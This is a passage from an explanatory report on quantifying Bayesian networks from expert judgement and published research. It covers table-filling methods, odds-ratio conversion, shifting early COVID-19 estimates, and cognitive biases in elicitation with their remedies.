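| Functional interpolation, best version | 32 | 0.25 | 63% |

Eliciting three extra numbers, one for each parent, cut InterBeta's divergence by about 40%. Blomaard and colleagues recommend this version as the best balance between effort and accuracy, though it still got the most likely state wrong in about a quarter of the rows. More questions did not always help. Adding a third row, with every parent in a middle state, raised the divergence from 0.13 to 0.65.

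InterBeta's lead on this table also does not hold for most of the others. In the full results, functional interpolation with beta curves diverged less than InterBeta with parent weights on 13 of the 16 polar bear tables, and ranked nodes diverged less than InterBeta on 9. Functional interpolation needs more judgements, so InterBeta may still be the better choice when time is short. On the pollinator table, functional interpolation reproduced the experts' figures exactly, but only because every parent had two states, so experts had to fill in all eight rows.

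In this study, a computer, rather than the experts, searched for the weights and other inputs that brought each method closest to the known table, so the figures measure how well each formula could do with ideal inputs. Experts would give less accurate inputs and might find some kinds harder to judge than others. Blomaard and colleagues counted every number as equally demanding because they had no better measure. They want a trial in which separate groups of experts use different methods.

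The expert tables may also be wrong. Fenton's engineers found that people become inconsistent as they fill in a large table, so a smooth calculated table may sometimes be closer to reality than the expert judgements it fails to match. Testing this would require tables with known frequencies.

### Two methods on the same networks

Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, worked with real experts at a Brazilian software laboratory. They studied two networks, one for choosing which features to build next and one for choosing between interface designs. Each network estimates whether an option's overall value is low, medium or high. For each network, two members of the laboratory filled in the tables using both the weighted sum algorithm and ranked nodes, with the same diagram and prior probabilities for both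 methods. Collecting the weighted sum judgements took 93 minutes for six tables in the first network and 41 minutes for four in the second.

Perkusich and colleagues then ran 15 invented scenarios, a common way of checking a finished model, and compared the networks' most likely values with those the experts expected. The weighted sum networks matched all 7 expectations for features and 6 of 8 for designs. The ranked nodes networks matched 4 of 7 and 4 of 8.

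They also entered options that the teams had really discussed in earlier meetings. Both methods put chosen options at the top of the ranking, so a manager who wanted only a shortlist could have used either. The probabilities behind the rankings were very different, as three of the nine designs show:

| Design | Team's decision | Weighted sum: low / medium / high | Ranked nodes: low / medium / high |
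|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chosen | 21% / 3% / 76% | 0% / 6% / 94% |
| 1 | Rejected | 77% / 3% / 20% | 0% / 11% / 89% |
| 6 | Rejected | 24% / 6% / 70% | 0% / 95% / 5% |

Perkusich and colleagues measured the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The median was 0.304 for features and 0.340 for designs, and design 6 reached 0.890. The weighted sum figures for designs 1 and 2 have the same two peaks as Das's example, with almost no probability between them.

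This study does not establish which method is better. The experts gave their weighted sum judgements in person with a facilitator. For ranked nodes, they filled in spreadsheets remotely, and specialists then chose the formula and fitted the weights. Some of the difference in results may come from the help they had. The expected outcomes came from the same experts who supplied the judgements, so comparing a network with them tests whether it reflects those experts' views. The teams' past choices were also not necessarily good ones. An earlier comparison cited by Perkusich and colleagues, in which one expert estimated software costs, also found that the weighted sum was more accurate and ranked nodes took less work.

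But the size of the gap matters whichever method is better. A hospital that wants to know which patients to see first may get much the same order from either method. If it sends patients home when their risk is below 5%, the choice of method may affect who goes home. A modeller who reports only the final probabilities hides this choice, so the record should include the method, the weights and the rows that the experts judged themselves.

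Perkusich and colleagues recommend trying a method on a few typical tables before using it on the whole network. The most useful rows to check are those where the causes have opposing effects, because the methods differ most there. In the recovery example, the modeller could ask the expert for two more judgements, about patients with bad lungs and a good heart, and compare them with the calculated row. If they differ greatly, the modeller can combine the parents in a different way, or enter the expert's figures for that row and use the formula for the rest.

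## How are numbers taken from published research that is still changing?

Some of the numbers in a table, such as the strength of one cause or the probabilities in the worst row, can come from published research, which leaves the experts more time for entries that nobody has measured. But researchers have usually measured something slightly different from the quantity in the table, and in the first months of a new disease their figures can change within weeks. The modeller therefore has to define the quantity, find studies of it, judge how closely their patients resemble the model's, convert the reported statistic, record the source and date, and widen the uncertainty.

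### Defining the quantity and choosing studies

The definition of a probability has to state which group of people it applies to. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* (Verity, Okell and colleagues, 2020) lists the fatality estimates that other researchers had produced by early March 2020. They were 8–28% for hospital patients, 2–8% for all reported cases, and 0.2–1.6% for everyone infected, including people with mild illness. These figures can all be right because each has a different denominator. A modeller who uses a hospital figure for the chance that an infected person dies will overestimate it at least fivefold.

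A thorough literature search takes longer than an emergency allows. *Reliability of Early Estimates of the Basic Reproduction Number of COVID-19* (Dhungel, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed how contagious the disease was, and found 151 usable articles among the 15,714 screened. A modeller with two weeks can start from the newest review and add studies published since. The original papers are still worth checking, because a review may have combined groups that the model treats separately.

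*Distribird* (Süli, Eigner and Hollós, 2026) describes a program that searches the literature and builds a probability distribution from the values it finds, with explicit rules for how much a study of other patients should count. A value from a closely matching study gets a weight of 1, a partly matching one 0.6 and a poorly matching one 0.25. The program also multiplies each weight by the square root of the sample size, so a study of 400 patients counts twice as much as an equally well-matched study of 100. If at least two values match closely or partly, it drops the poor matches. The weights are arbitrary, but a critic can change them and see how the distribution changes.

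### Converting the reported statistic

Medical papers often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% risk means odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 3 turns this into 3 to 9, which is a probability of 3/12, or 25%. Reading the odds ratio as a ratio of risks would give 30%. If p is the risk among people without the cause and OR is the odds ratio, then

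risk with the cause = OR × p / (1 − p + OR × p)

| Risk without the cause | Correct risk with an odds ratio of 3 | Risk if misread as a ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 3% |
| 10% | 25% | 30% |
| 40% | 67% | 120% |

The mistake is harmless for rare outcomes and gives impossible results for common ones.

Papers may give only the risk among all patients, whereas p is the risk among those without the cause. If 20% of patients have diabetes, 10% of all patients become severely ill, and the odds ratio for diabetes is 3, the risk is about 7.6% without diabetes and 19.7% with it. A modeller who used 10% as the baseline would overstate both risks.

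Many studies start from people who are already ill and report how many have some risk factor, which is P(diabetes | severe illness). The table needs P(severe illness | diabetes), and converting one to the other requires a base rate. Suppose 30% of severely ill patients have diabetes, and 10% of all infected people do. If 5% of infected people become severely ill, the risk for someone with diabetes is 0.3 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 15%. If only 1% do, it is 3%. The odds ratio is the same in both directions (about 4.4 in the first case), so a modeller can take it from a study that compares patients with healthy people, provided another source supplies the baseline.

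Multiplying odds ratios from separate studies can count the same effect twice when the causes tend to occur together. Suppose that diabetes raises the risk of severe illness from 10% to 25%, and obesity has no effect of its own. Half of obese patients have diabetes, compared with a tenth of the others. Severe illness will then affect 17.5% of obese patients and 11.5% of the others, and a study that looks only at obesity will report an odds ratio of 1.6. A modeller who multiplies the odds by 3 for diabetes and by 1.6 for obesity gets a 35% risk for a patient with both, when the true figure is 25%, because the odds ratio for obesity reflects the effect of diabetes.

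Both odds ratios should come from one analysis that included both factors. The causal diagram helps to decide what else that analysis should have included. For example, if diabetes causes harm partly by damaging the lungs, an analysis that also held lung damage fixed would leave that part of the effect out of the odds ratio for diabetes.

### How early figures on COVID-19 went wrong

Hospitals in a new outbreak mostly find the patients who are sick enough to come in. Verity and colleagues first calculated a death rate of 3.67% from 70,117 cases in mainland China. Adjusting for missed cases and the population's ages lowered this to 1.38%. They then estimated how many people had the virus, using test results from foreign residents who had flown home from Wuhan, and put the risk of death among everyone infected at 0.66% (range 0.39% to 1.33%).

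Deaths also lag behind cases, which pushes a simple ratio of deaths to cases the other way. Verity and colleagues estimated, from only 24 deaths, that patients died an average of 17.8 days after their first symptoms. Cases were then growing by about 15% a day. If every death took exactly 17.8 days, only about 8% of the people who had fallen ill so far would have been ill long enough to die, so the ratio would be about a twelfth of its true value. Their 3.67% estimate already corrects for this delay.

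A risk estimated in one population may also not apply to another. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), a later analysis of thousands of antibody surveys, puts the risk of dying from an infection at 0.06% at age 30, 1.0% at age 60 and 20% at age 90. The overall risk varied more than thirtyfold between countries, and differences in age structure accounted for 74% of the variation among 39 countries. A modeller should therefore use the risk at each age rather than the overall figure. The average risk would be about 0.53% in a town where half the people are 30 and half are 60, and about 0.25% where 80% are 30 and the rest are 60. In a Bayesian network, making age a parent of the outcome allows the model to combine the risk at each age with the local age distribution.

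The basic reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. A model of one patient's illness does not need it, but its history is unusually well documented because researchers estimated it so often in 2020. Dhungel and colleagues pooled 81 papers, whose estimates ranged from 0.4 to 12.58, and arrived at 2.66. They also grouped the studies by month of publication. The table shows their first and last groups alongside the fatality risk from the antibody surveys and two intervals from *Early reports of epidemiological parameters of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of estimates up to April 2020.

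| Quantity | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number | 3.87 (papers from January 2020) | 2.04 (papers from August 2020) |
| Time from one patient's symptoms to those of the person they infect | 7.5 days (late January) | 4–5 days (early March) |
| Time from infection to symptoms | 5–6 days | 5–6 days |
| Risk of death if infected, median country | 0.47% (April 2020) | 0.31% (January 2021) |

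Three of the four figures fell, but not always because the early estimates were wrong. The risk of death probably fell because treatment improved. The time between one patient's symptoms and those of the person they infect can shorten when hospitals isolate patients sooner, because patients then infect others only early in their illness. The time from infection to symptoms depends mainly on biology, and it hardly changed. A modeller can use this difference between biology and medical care to decide which early numbers to trust for longer.

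The fall in the reproduction number has several possible causes. Later papers covered more countries, and the pooled estimate was 4.09 for the United States and 1.91 for India. Some early estimates were also too high because a rise in testing was taken for a rise in infections. *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty* cites an analysis whose estimate dropped from 5.47 to 3.30 under the assumption that the share of cases reported had doubled within a few days in January. The usual methods can themselves overestimate the number, as they often did on simulated outbreaks in *A Comparative Analysis of Statistical Methods to Estimate the Reproduction Number*.

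Publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often, probably contributed. Dhungel and colleagues found that small studies gave suspiciously high numbers. A standard correction, which adds the small studies that seem to be missing, lowered the pooled figure from 2.66 to 1.82, which they consider too low for a virus that spread as this one did. The correction is not safe to apply automatically, because small studies may have given high figures for other reasons, such as describing outbreaks in crowded places like cruise ships. Peer review may have filtered out some of the excess. An early comparison in *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* gives an average of 2.5 for peer-reviewed studies and 3.6 for preprints.

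Early figures can also make a disease look less dangerous. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (2020) reports that estimates of how long cases took to double varied widely between January and March, but the longest, five to seven days, dominated the literature even after better figures were available.

Several papers may also describe the same patients. Verity and colleagues took their figures on severe illness by age from a preprint, since withdrawn, on 3,665 of the Chinese cases that they analysed elsewhere in the article. A modeller who averaged the preprint and the article would count those patients twice. Suppose that three papers each report a sensitivity of 70%, all from the same 100 patients. Treating them as 300 patients narrows the 95% range from about ±9 percentage points to about ±5 without any new data. Modellers should therefore record the hospital and the dates of the sample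 as well as the paper.

A paper's own interval is rarely wide enough, because it leaves out the chance that the method or the data are flawed. The estimate of 5.47 came with a 95% range of 4.16 to 7.10, and widening that range by half would still have excluded 3.30. Süli and colleagues' program widens the spread by half when it has two to four values. With a single value, it uses the study's own uncertainty, or half the value if the study reports none. It does not widen the spread for five or more values, which is risky if those values come from some of the same patients. It is safer to set the width by estimating how far the answer would move if the most doubtful assumption were wrong, as in the reporting example.

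### Where the testing network's numbers came from

When Wu and colleagues built their network of COVID-19 testing, published false-negative rates ranged from 1.8% to 58%. They suspected that much of this variation came from differences between the studies in patients' ages, test timing, sample type and laboratory method. Averaging the rates would have hidden these differences, so the network has separate variables for them.

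The modellers chose rough probabilities that made the whole model behave as they and the specialists expected. Their variable dictionary cites publications for the variables and arrows where possible, but they did not present each probability as an estimate from a particular study. They put the probability tables in an online repository where they could post updates.

The article also shows a two-variable version of the network, with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, whereas Watson and colleagues had used 70% and 5%. If 10% of the people swabbed are infected, a positive result means a 61% chance of infection with Watson and colleagues' figures and a 99% chance with the article's. Both articles used these numbers as illustrations, so a modeller who copied either pair would be treating an example as a measurement.

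The larger network's answers also depend heavily on how common the virus is locally. For a patient with a cough, no known exposure and a negative test, the model gives a 0.3% chance of infection when prevalence is 0.1%, and 14.6% when it is 5%. If the patient is breathless instead of coughing, the chance at 5% prevalence is 76.5%. A doctor who believed that figure would ignore the negative test, even though the figure comes from rough probabilities. Wu and colleagues say that users must estimate some of the model's numbers from data before relying on it, including local prevalence and the amount of virus at each body site over time.

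### Combining publications with experts' judgement

The quickest way to combine expert judgement with published results is to let experts choose among studies, as Watson and colleagues did when they took a sensitivity from the bottom of a published range. But people may choose the number they already favour. Dhungel and colleagues argue that governments did this in 2020. That March, Britain's chief scientific adviser spoke of a herd immunity threshold of 60%, the share of people who must be immune before an epidemic shrinks. The threshold is 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number, so 60% implies an R of 2.5, and only 31% of the estimates then in print were that low. However, Dhungel and colleagues' own pooled estimate of 2.66 gives a threshold of 62%, which weakens their example. A modeller can reduce the risk of biased selection by asking experts to judge each study's patients and methods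 before they see its result.

Experts can also adjust a published value. Suppose 4% of reported cases die, and the experts think testing finds between a fifth and a half of all infections. If nearly all deaths are among the reported cases, an infected person's risk of death is between 0.8% and 2%. The modeller should record the 4% separately from the experts' estimate of the share of infections found, so that a measurement from an antibody survey can later replace the estimate.

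A third method treats the published value as a prior and updates it with local data. The modeller can represent the prior as a beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of patients. For example, a sensitivity of 70% with the weight of 20 patients is a beta distribution with parameters 14 and 6. If the local hospital then tests 30 people known to have the infection and 27 are positive, the new estimate is (14 + 27) / (20 + 30), or 82%. If the published value had the weight of 200 patients, the result would be 73%. The modeller chooses the weight by judging how well the study fits the local patients, and it should be lower than the study's sample size when the fit is doubtful. For illnesses such as diabetes, the antibody-survey analysis used as priors the effects that another team had found among patients in 107 American hospitals.

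All three methods can count the same evidence twice. If an expert has read a study and gives its result as a personal estimate, pooling that estimate with the study makes the answer too certain. In SHELF, the experts first review a dossier of studies, so their final distribution already includes that evidence and the modeller should not combine it with the studies again. IDEA's first-round answers also reflect the literature, since experts remember what they have read. Local records can overlap with publications if the hospital contributed patients to the study that supplied the prior.

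Modellers can reduce the overlap between publications and expert judgement by using them for different information. Publications could supply what is specific to the new disease, and experts could supply knowledge that carries over from elsewhere, which Mascaro and colleagues call transferable. For example, a modeller might take the frequency of clots in COVID-19 patients from papers and ask specialists only how often a clot of a given size makes the heart fail.

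### Letting a program read the papers

Süli and colleagues estimate that building distributions from the literature for a twenty-parameter model can take days of reading. Their program uses language models to write search queries, find open-access papers, read them in full, extract the reported values and fit a distribution. For the time from infection to COVID-19 symptoms, it drew 85 values from 43 papers after dropping 12 that matched poorly. Each parameter took about 20 to 40 minutes on the researchers' own hardware.

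They tested it on 24 parameters in fields from hydrology to economics and compared it with asking the same language model for a distribution without a search. The score is 1 minus the distance between the distribution's peak and the value that best fits real data, with that distance expressed as a fraction of the allowed range. They set aside seven parameters whose best-fitting values lay beyond anything published. On the other 17, the program scored 83–84% with three models, and asking directly scored 76–84%. Reading the papers therefore made little difference to where the distribution peaked.

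The program lets a reviewer trace each distribution to the papers behind it. It also rejects requests for quantities that do not exist or that nobody could have measured. When the researchers gave the models 30 such requests without the program, the models returned a confident distribution for 11 of them.

The accuracy score is too lenient for a probability table. For a probability that could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, a score of 84% means an error of 16 percentage points. Estimating a test's specificity as 99.5% when it is 95% would score 95.5%, yet in the invented swab test that error raised the probability of infection after a positive result from 61% to 94%. The score also doesn't show whether the program misread a number or copied it correctly from an unrepresentative study.

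The program handles one measured quantity at a time, so a modeller filling a table would still have to convert odds ratios and check which variable each probability is conditioned on. The number of values can also be misleading, because the 85 values for COVID-19 come from only 43 papers, some of which may describe the same patients. For entries that strongly affect the model's conclusions, someone should check the numbers in the original papers and which patients they describe.

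## Which biases distort experts' probabilities, and what reduces them?

Even when a modeller draws on publications, experts still have to supply many of the numbers, and some of their mistakes are predictable. A bias is an error that tends to go in the same direction each time, whereas noise is scatter, as when a doctor answers the same question with 20% on Monday and 30% on Thursday. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, distinguish biases that usually persist, such as overconfidence and anchoring, from those that analysts can remove by explaining the logic or breaking up the question.

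### Overconfidence

In studies that Moore and Healy reviewed in 2008, people gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer to questions such as the length of the Nile, but the ranges contained it less than half the time. The error depends on the confidence level. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of investors whose 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges about right, and 50% ranges too wide.

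Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, describe two likely reasons why experts give ranges that are too narrow. People want to be informative, and a doctor who puts a test's sensitivity between 20% and 95% may feel unhelpful. People also tend to start from a best guess and work outwards until they reach a value that seems possible. A doctor whose best guess is 70% may stop at 60%, even though 45% also seems possible.

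Experts can be overconfident even when they admit uncertainty. In *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models*, a study of stress symptoms in children with burns, one expert said they were very uncertain and then gave a narrow distribution. The researchers had skipped training because the experts had little time.

Single probabilities can also be too extreme. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts of world events by 2,860 people. Outcomes that forecasters were 95% sure of happened 90% of the time, and those they were completely certain of happened only 84% of the time.

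If an expert's range for an entry in a probability table is too narrow, the modeller will vary that entry too little in a sensitivity analysis. Entries of 0% or 100% are worse, because evidence cannot change them. Unless logic or anatomy rules an outcome out, the modeller should give it a small probability instead of 0%.

### Anchoring and availability

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number seen beforehand. In a 1974 article, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. People may adjust too little from the number, or the number may bring similar values to mind. Welsh and Begg cite evidence that anchors affect experts as well as novices, and that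 warning people about the effect does not reduce it.

An expert who fills in a probability table row by row always has an anchor, the previous answer. Suppose the correct probabilities of severe illness are 80% with bad lungs and 20% with good lungs. An expert who starts from 80% and moves only two-thirds of the way to 20% gives 40% for good lungs, and the model understates how much the lungs matter. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest using several anchors, or different experts who start from different ones. They also cite an experiment in which people relied less on an anchor after thinking of reasons it might be wrong.

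Availability is the tendency to judge events as more common when examples come to mind easily. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how often various causes of death occurred. People thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, although diseases killed about sixteen times as many. A doctor who has just lost a patient to a blood clot may therefore enter too high a probability for clots. The first published cases of a new disease are often the most dramatic, so specialists who have only read about it are prone to the same bias. Statistics help, but experts can anchor on them, so in IDEA experts see them only after the first round.

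### Reversed probabilities and neglected base rates

People often confuse the probability of A given B with that of B given A. In 1982, the physician David Eddy described a breast X-ray that detects 79% of cancers and gives a false alarm in about 10% of women without cancer. If 1% of the women examined have cancer, a woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having it. About 95 of 100 doctors in Eddy's informal sample estimated that chance at about 75%, close to the share of cancers that the X-ray detects.

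The same mistake can put a badly wrong number into a table. Suppose 5% of patients have a clot in the lungs, and low blood oxygen occurs in 80% of them and 40% of other patients. The table for low oxygen should include the 80%, but a doctor who thinks about how many patients with low oxygen have a clot will answer about 10%. Asking "Of 100 patients with a clot, how many have low oxygen?" makes clear which probability is needed.

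Eddy's doctors also neglected the base rate, which here was the rarity of cancer. A 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky showed how strong this neglect can be. They told some people that a man came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Everyone read a description of the man that gave no clue to his job. Both sets of people put the probability that he was an engineer at 50%, when it should have been 70% for the first set and 30% for the second.

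Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider base-rate neglect easy to correct, because the analyst can ask for the base rate separately and use a formula to combine it with the expert's other judgements. A Bayesian network does this automatically. But experts can still neglect base rates within a row of a conditional probability table, for example by judging how well a young patient's symptoms fit a clot and forgetting that clots are rare at that age. The formula also cannot correct wrong inputs. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, report a study in which probabilities that analysts calculated from people's simpler judgements were no better calibrated than those people gave directly.

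### How the question divides the outcomes

Experts' probabilities also depend on which outcomes the question lists. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram put 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without three of its main branches, so they should have put 47% under "other", but they put only 14% there.

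People also tend to start by spreading probability evenly over the categories they are shown, then adjust too little. Zihlmann changed the default suggested by a question's design and found that people's stated beliefs changed with it, even when they were paid more for accurate answers. The effect appeared in four domains, including sports betting and official inflation expectations.

Experts tend to spread probability too evenly across the states they are given. Modellers often choose the number of states to save work, so this bias can change their results without anyone noticing. Suppose an expert believes 10% of patients will become severely ill, but gives an answer weighted 75% towards that belief and 25% towards an even split. With two states, severe and not severe, the expert says 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. If the modeller divides "not severe" into four states, making five in total,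 the same expert says 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 20% = 12.5%. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend that experts rank the outcomes before giving ratios between them, or judge broad groups before dividing them. A modeller can also ask the same question with two different sets of states and compare the answers.

### Stakes and blame

Some experts have a reason to prefer one answer. A researcher who developed a drug may overestimate its effect, perhaps without knowing it. Software developers underestimate how long projects will take even when nothing rewards them for it. Other experts err toward caution. A doctor is more likely to get blamed for missing a clot than for ordering an unnecessary scan, and so may overstate the risk of a clot.

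When experts raise each probability in a causal chain to be safe, the errors multiply. If each of three steps has a 20% probability given the steps before it, the whole chain has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. An expert who says 30% for each step makes it 2.7%, more than three times too high. Experts should therefore give their honest estimates, and decision-makers can then account explicitly for the consequences of mistakes.

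Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider all such biases hard to correct, and found only anecdotal evidence for the pull towards a favoured option. They suggest recruiting experts with opposing interests and using scoring rules, which reward experts most for stating what they really believe. But analysts can't score a probability for a variable that no one observes. They can still ask experts for written reasons, which *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends to make hidden biases easier to notice.

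Hypothetical bets can also check an expert's median. If the median is 70, betting that the true value is above 70 should seem as attractive as betting that it is below. An expert who prefers one side should move the median toward it. Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, found this quite effective for correcting medians.

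### Groups and shared sources

Moore and colleagues cite research that gives some support to both sides of the dispute over consensus. Groups can become more confident without becoming more accurate, especially when the most confident members have the most influence. But having to justify an answer can also make people more self-critical.

*Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* describes a study of risks to bays in New Zealand in which experts gave wider ranges for their estimates after a workshop than before it. The researchers interpret this as reduced overconfidence, which is right only if the first ranges were too narrow.

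Asking experts privately does not help when they have all learned from the same sources, as many of the Australian specialists had, because averaging removes only errors that differ between people. Suppose ten experts each have a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they trained together or read the same early reports, the average has a typical error of about 7 points, and adding a hundred more such experts would hardly reduce it. Adding one specialist from another field or country may therefore improve the average more than adding several close colleagues.

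### Noise and fatigue

Experts can also give different answers when they judge the same case twice. In a 2016 article on noise, Kahneman and colleagues reported that software developers' time estimates for the same task on two different days differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Neither group was estimating probabilities, so the amount of inconsistency may differ when experts fill in probability tables.

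Random error in an expert's answers can reverse the order of rows in a probability table. Suppose the true entries are 20% and 25%, and each answer has a random error of about 5 points. The expert will reverse them about a quarter of the time, and the model will then show a harmful cause as protective. Random error can also look like overconfidence. It pushes some answers up to values like 97%, so the highest answers are too high on average. Wright and colleagues cite research showing that random error explains much, but not all, of the miscalibration in studies of probability judgement.

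Averaging a person's repeated estimates reduces noise, provided that they don't just repeat their first answer. In one of Welsh and Begg's experiments, people estimated the number of circles in a picture ten times. Their averaged estimates were wrong by 31% when the ten attempts came in a row, and by 24% when the same picture reappeared among others. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) found that a second guess from the same person gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking somebody else, rising to a third after three weeks. In an emergency, asking another expert is usually better, but having an expert repeat ten entries in a later session takes little effort and measures how noisy their estimates are.

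Long question lists probably add to the noise, but the evidence is indirect. In Mandel and colleagues' first two experiments, which mixed the estimation task with other tests, about 75% of people's sets of answers were complete and consistent. The figure rose to 89% in a third experiment, which put the task first. That experiment also added reminders and a stricter attention check, so the earlier position may not explain the rise. Modellers should put the most influential tables first and give different experts the remaining tables in different orders, so that they aren't all most tired on the same questions.

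### Changing how the question is asked

Mandel and colleagues tested IDEA's practice of asking for the lowest and highest values before the best guess. In their three experiments, 550 members of the public estimated percentages such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Some gave their best guess first, and others gave it last. In eight of nine tests, the order did not significantly affect the accuracy of the best guess.

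The average error was smaller when people gave the bounds first in all three experiments, by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points out of about 22. The pooled effect was 0.285 standard deviations, which is small but probably real. The order did not change the width of the ranges, which contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time after rescaling to 80% confidence. Experts might benefit more than the public, but Mandel and colleagues did not test experts.

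Asking for a whole distribution should also make people think about unlikely values, but there is good reason not to rely on it to cure overconfidence. Earlier studies had found that it produced wider ranges than asking for a 90% range directly. Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people were putting some probability in every category only because the category was there. In ten experiments, participants predicted such things as football scores, some then filled in a distribution, and all were asked how sure they were that their prediction was close. Filling in the distribution usually raised people's confidence, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed. This does not show that the distributions themselves were too narrow.

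Ferretti's later study, *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* (2022), found that hypothetical bets and arguments against an expert's finished range were also not very effective at widening it. It was more effective to have software stretch the range automatically and then have the expert give probabilities again for values across the wider range.

People can often improve a probability by answering several related questions and adjusting the answers to be consistent. Suppose an expert gives a patient a 70% chance of recovering and, asked separately, a 50% chance of not recovering. The nearest pair that adds up to 100% is 60% and 40%. Mandel and colleagues cite an experiment in which adjusting four related judgements this way improved accuracy by 0.96 standard deviations, more than three times the gain from asking for bounds first. But Wright and colleagues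 found no link between how consistent people's forecasts were and how well calibrated they were, so the gain may not extend to every kind of question.

### Choosing between two numbers

More-or-less elicitation asks the expert to choose between values instead of estimating one. The analyst sets a very wide starting range, and a program draws two values from it at random. The expert chooses the one closer to the truth and states a confidence from 50% to 100%. Suppose the values are 20% and 60%, and the expert picks 20%. If the expert is certain, the program discards everything above the midpoint, 40%. If the expert is 70% confident, the program keeps the range and records a best guess 70% of the way from 60% to 20%, which is 32%. After ten choices, it averages the usable best guesses and reports the range that remains.

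Welsh and Begg tested a new elicitation method on 158 oil industry staff, who forecast prices, shares and the weather. The staff were supposed to be certain that their ranges contained the true value, but the ranges they gave in answer to direct questions missed it about 25% of the time. With the new method, this fell to about 7%. In a test with circles, the first two values on the screen had almost no correlation with the final estimate, so the method seems to avoid anchoring.

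Much of the improvement came from wider ranges. In the circles test, the remaining range averaged 264 out of a starting range of 400, compared with 72 to 84 for direct questions, so it was likely to contain the true value. The method did less well on general-knowledge questions with percentages as answers. Its overconfidence there was 20 points, compared with 18 and 25 for two direct methods, although its ranges contained the truth more often. It may therefore do less well on probability tables, where every entry is a percentage. It also took 90 seconds per question, compared with 39 for the quickest direct method, so 300 entries would take an expert seven and a half hours.

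### Training and feedback

The best evidence for training comes from the forecasting tournament. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of online training. The training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened before, warned them about overconfidence, and tested them with feedback. Overconfidence here is the average confidence minus the percentage of forecasts that came true:

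| | No training | One hour of training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.3 points | 2.0 points |
| In a team | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |

The training's effect lasted the whole forecasting year. Teams improved accuracy more than calibration, and the difference between 4.3 and 2.8 is not statistically significant. The team members never met and did not have to agree, so the result is weak evidence about panels that meet in person.

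These forecasters were already well calibrated, and they saw their scores whenever questions closed. Experts on a new disease often get no such scores. Wright and colleagues attribute weather forecasters' good calibration partly to quick, clear feedback. But feedback is not enough if people don't pay attention to it. Wright and colleagues cite a study of blackjack dealers who saw thousands of hands a week but were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands occurred.

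Training does not always make experts statistically accurate. In *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, a study of three African countries, experts attended dedicated training sessions, but all of them scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy on Cooke's test. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends training but describes the evidence for it from health care as weak.

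A typical training session has several rounds. Experts in *Assessing expected utility and profitability to support decision-making for disease control strategies*, a study of heather growing, gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the answers to practice questions, compared them with the answers, and discussed what had gone wrong. They also learned the "equivalent bet", in which an expert chooses between winning a prize if the true value is inside the range and winning it on a wheel with a 90% chance of success. An expert who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range.

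### What a short project can afford

| Remedy | Extra time for each expert | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording questions as counts in a stated direction | None | Sensible, but not tested in these experiments |
| Bounds before the best guess | Three short answers per question | Small gain for best guesses, none for ranges |
| Related questions, adjusted to agree | About three short answers per question | One large gain, but mixed results elsewhere |
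| Stretching ranges and asking again | A few minutes per quantity | Promising, from tests with general-knowledge questions |
| More-or-less elicitation | About 50 seconds per quantity | Good for forecasts, doubtful for percentages |
| One session of training | An hour | Good in forecasting, mixed among experts |
| Repeated practice with feedback | 12 to 23 hours over many sessions | Some gain, which fades and carries over poorly |

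If only two weeks are available, an hour of training on questions from the experts' own field is reasonable, since it also shows who has misunderstood the task. As with the Dutch scale, the slower methods are best kept for the most influential entries. For the rest, the modeller can assume that the ranges are too narrow and widen them before the sensitivity analysis, which takes none of the experts' time.

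## How accurate have expert judgements been once the answers were known?

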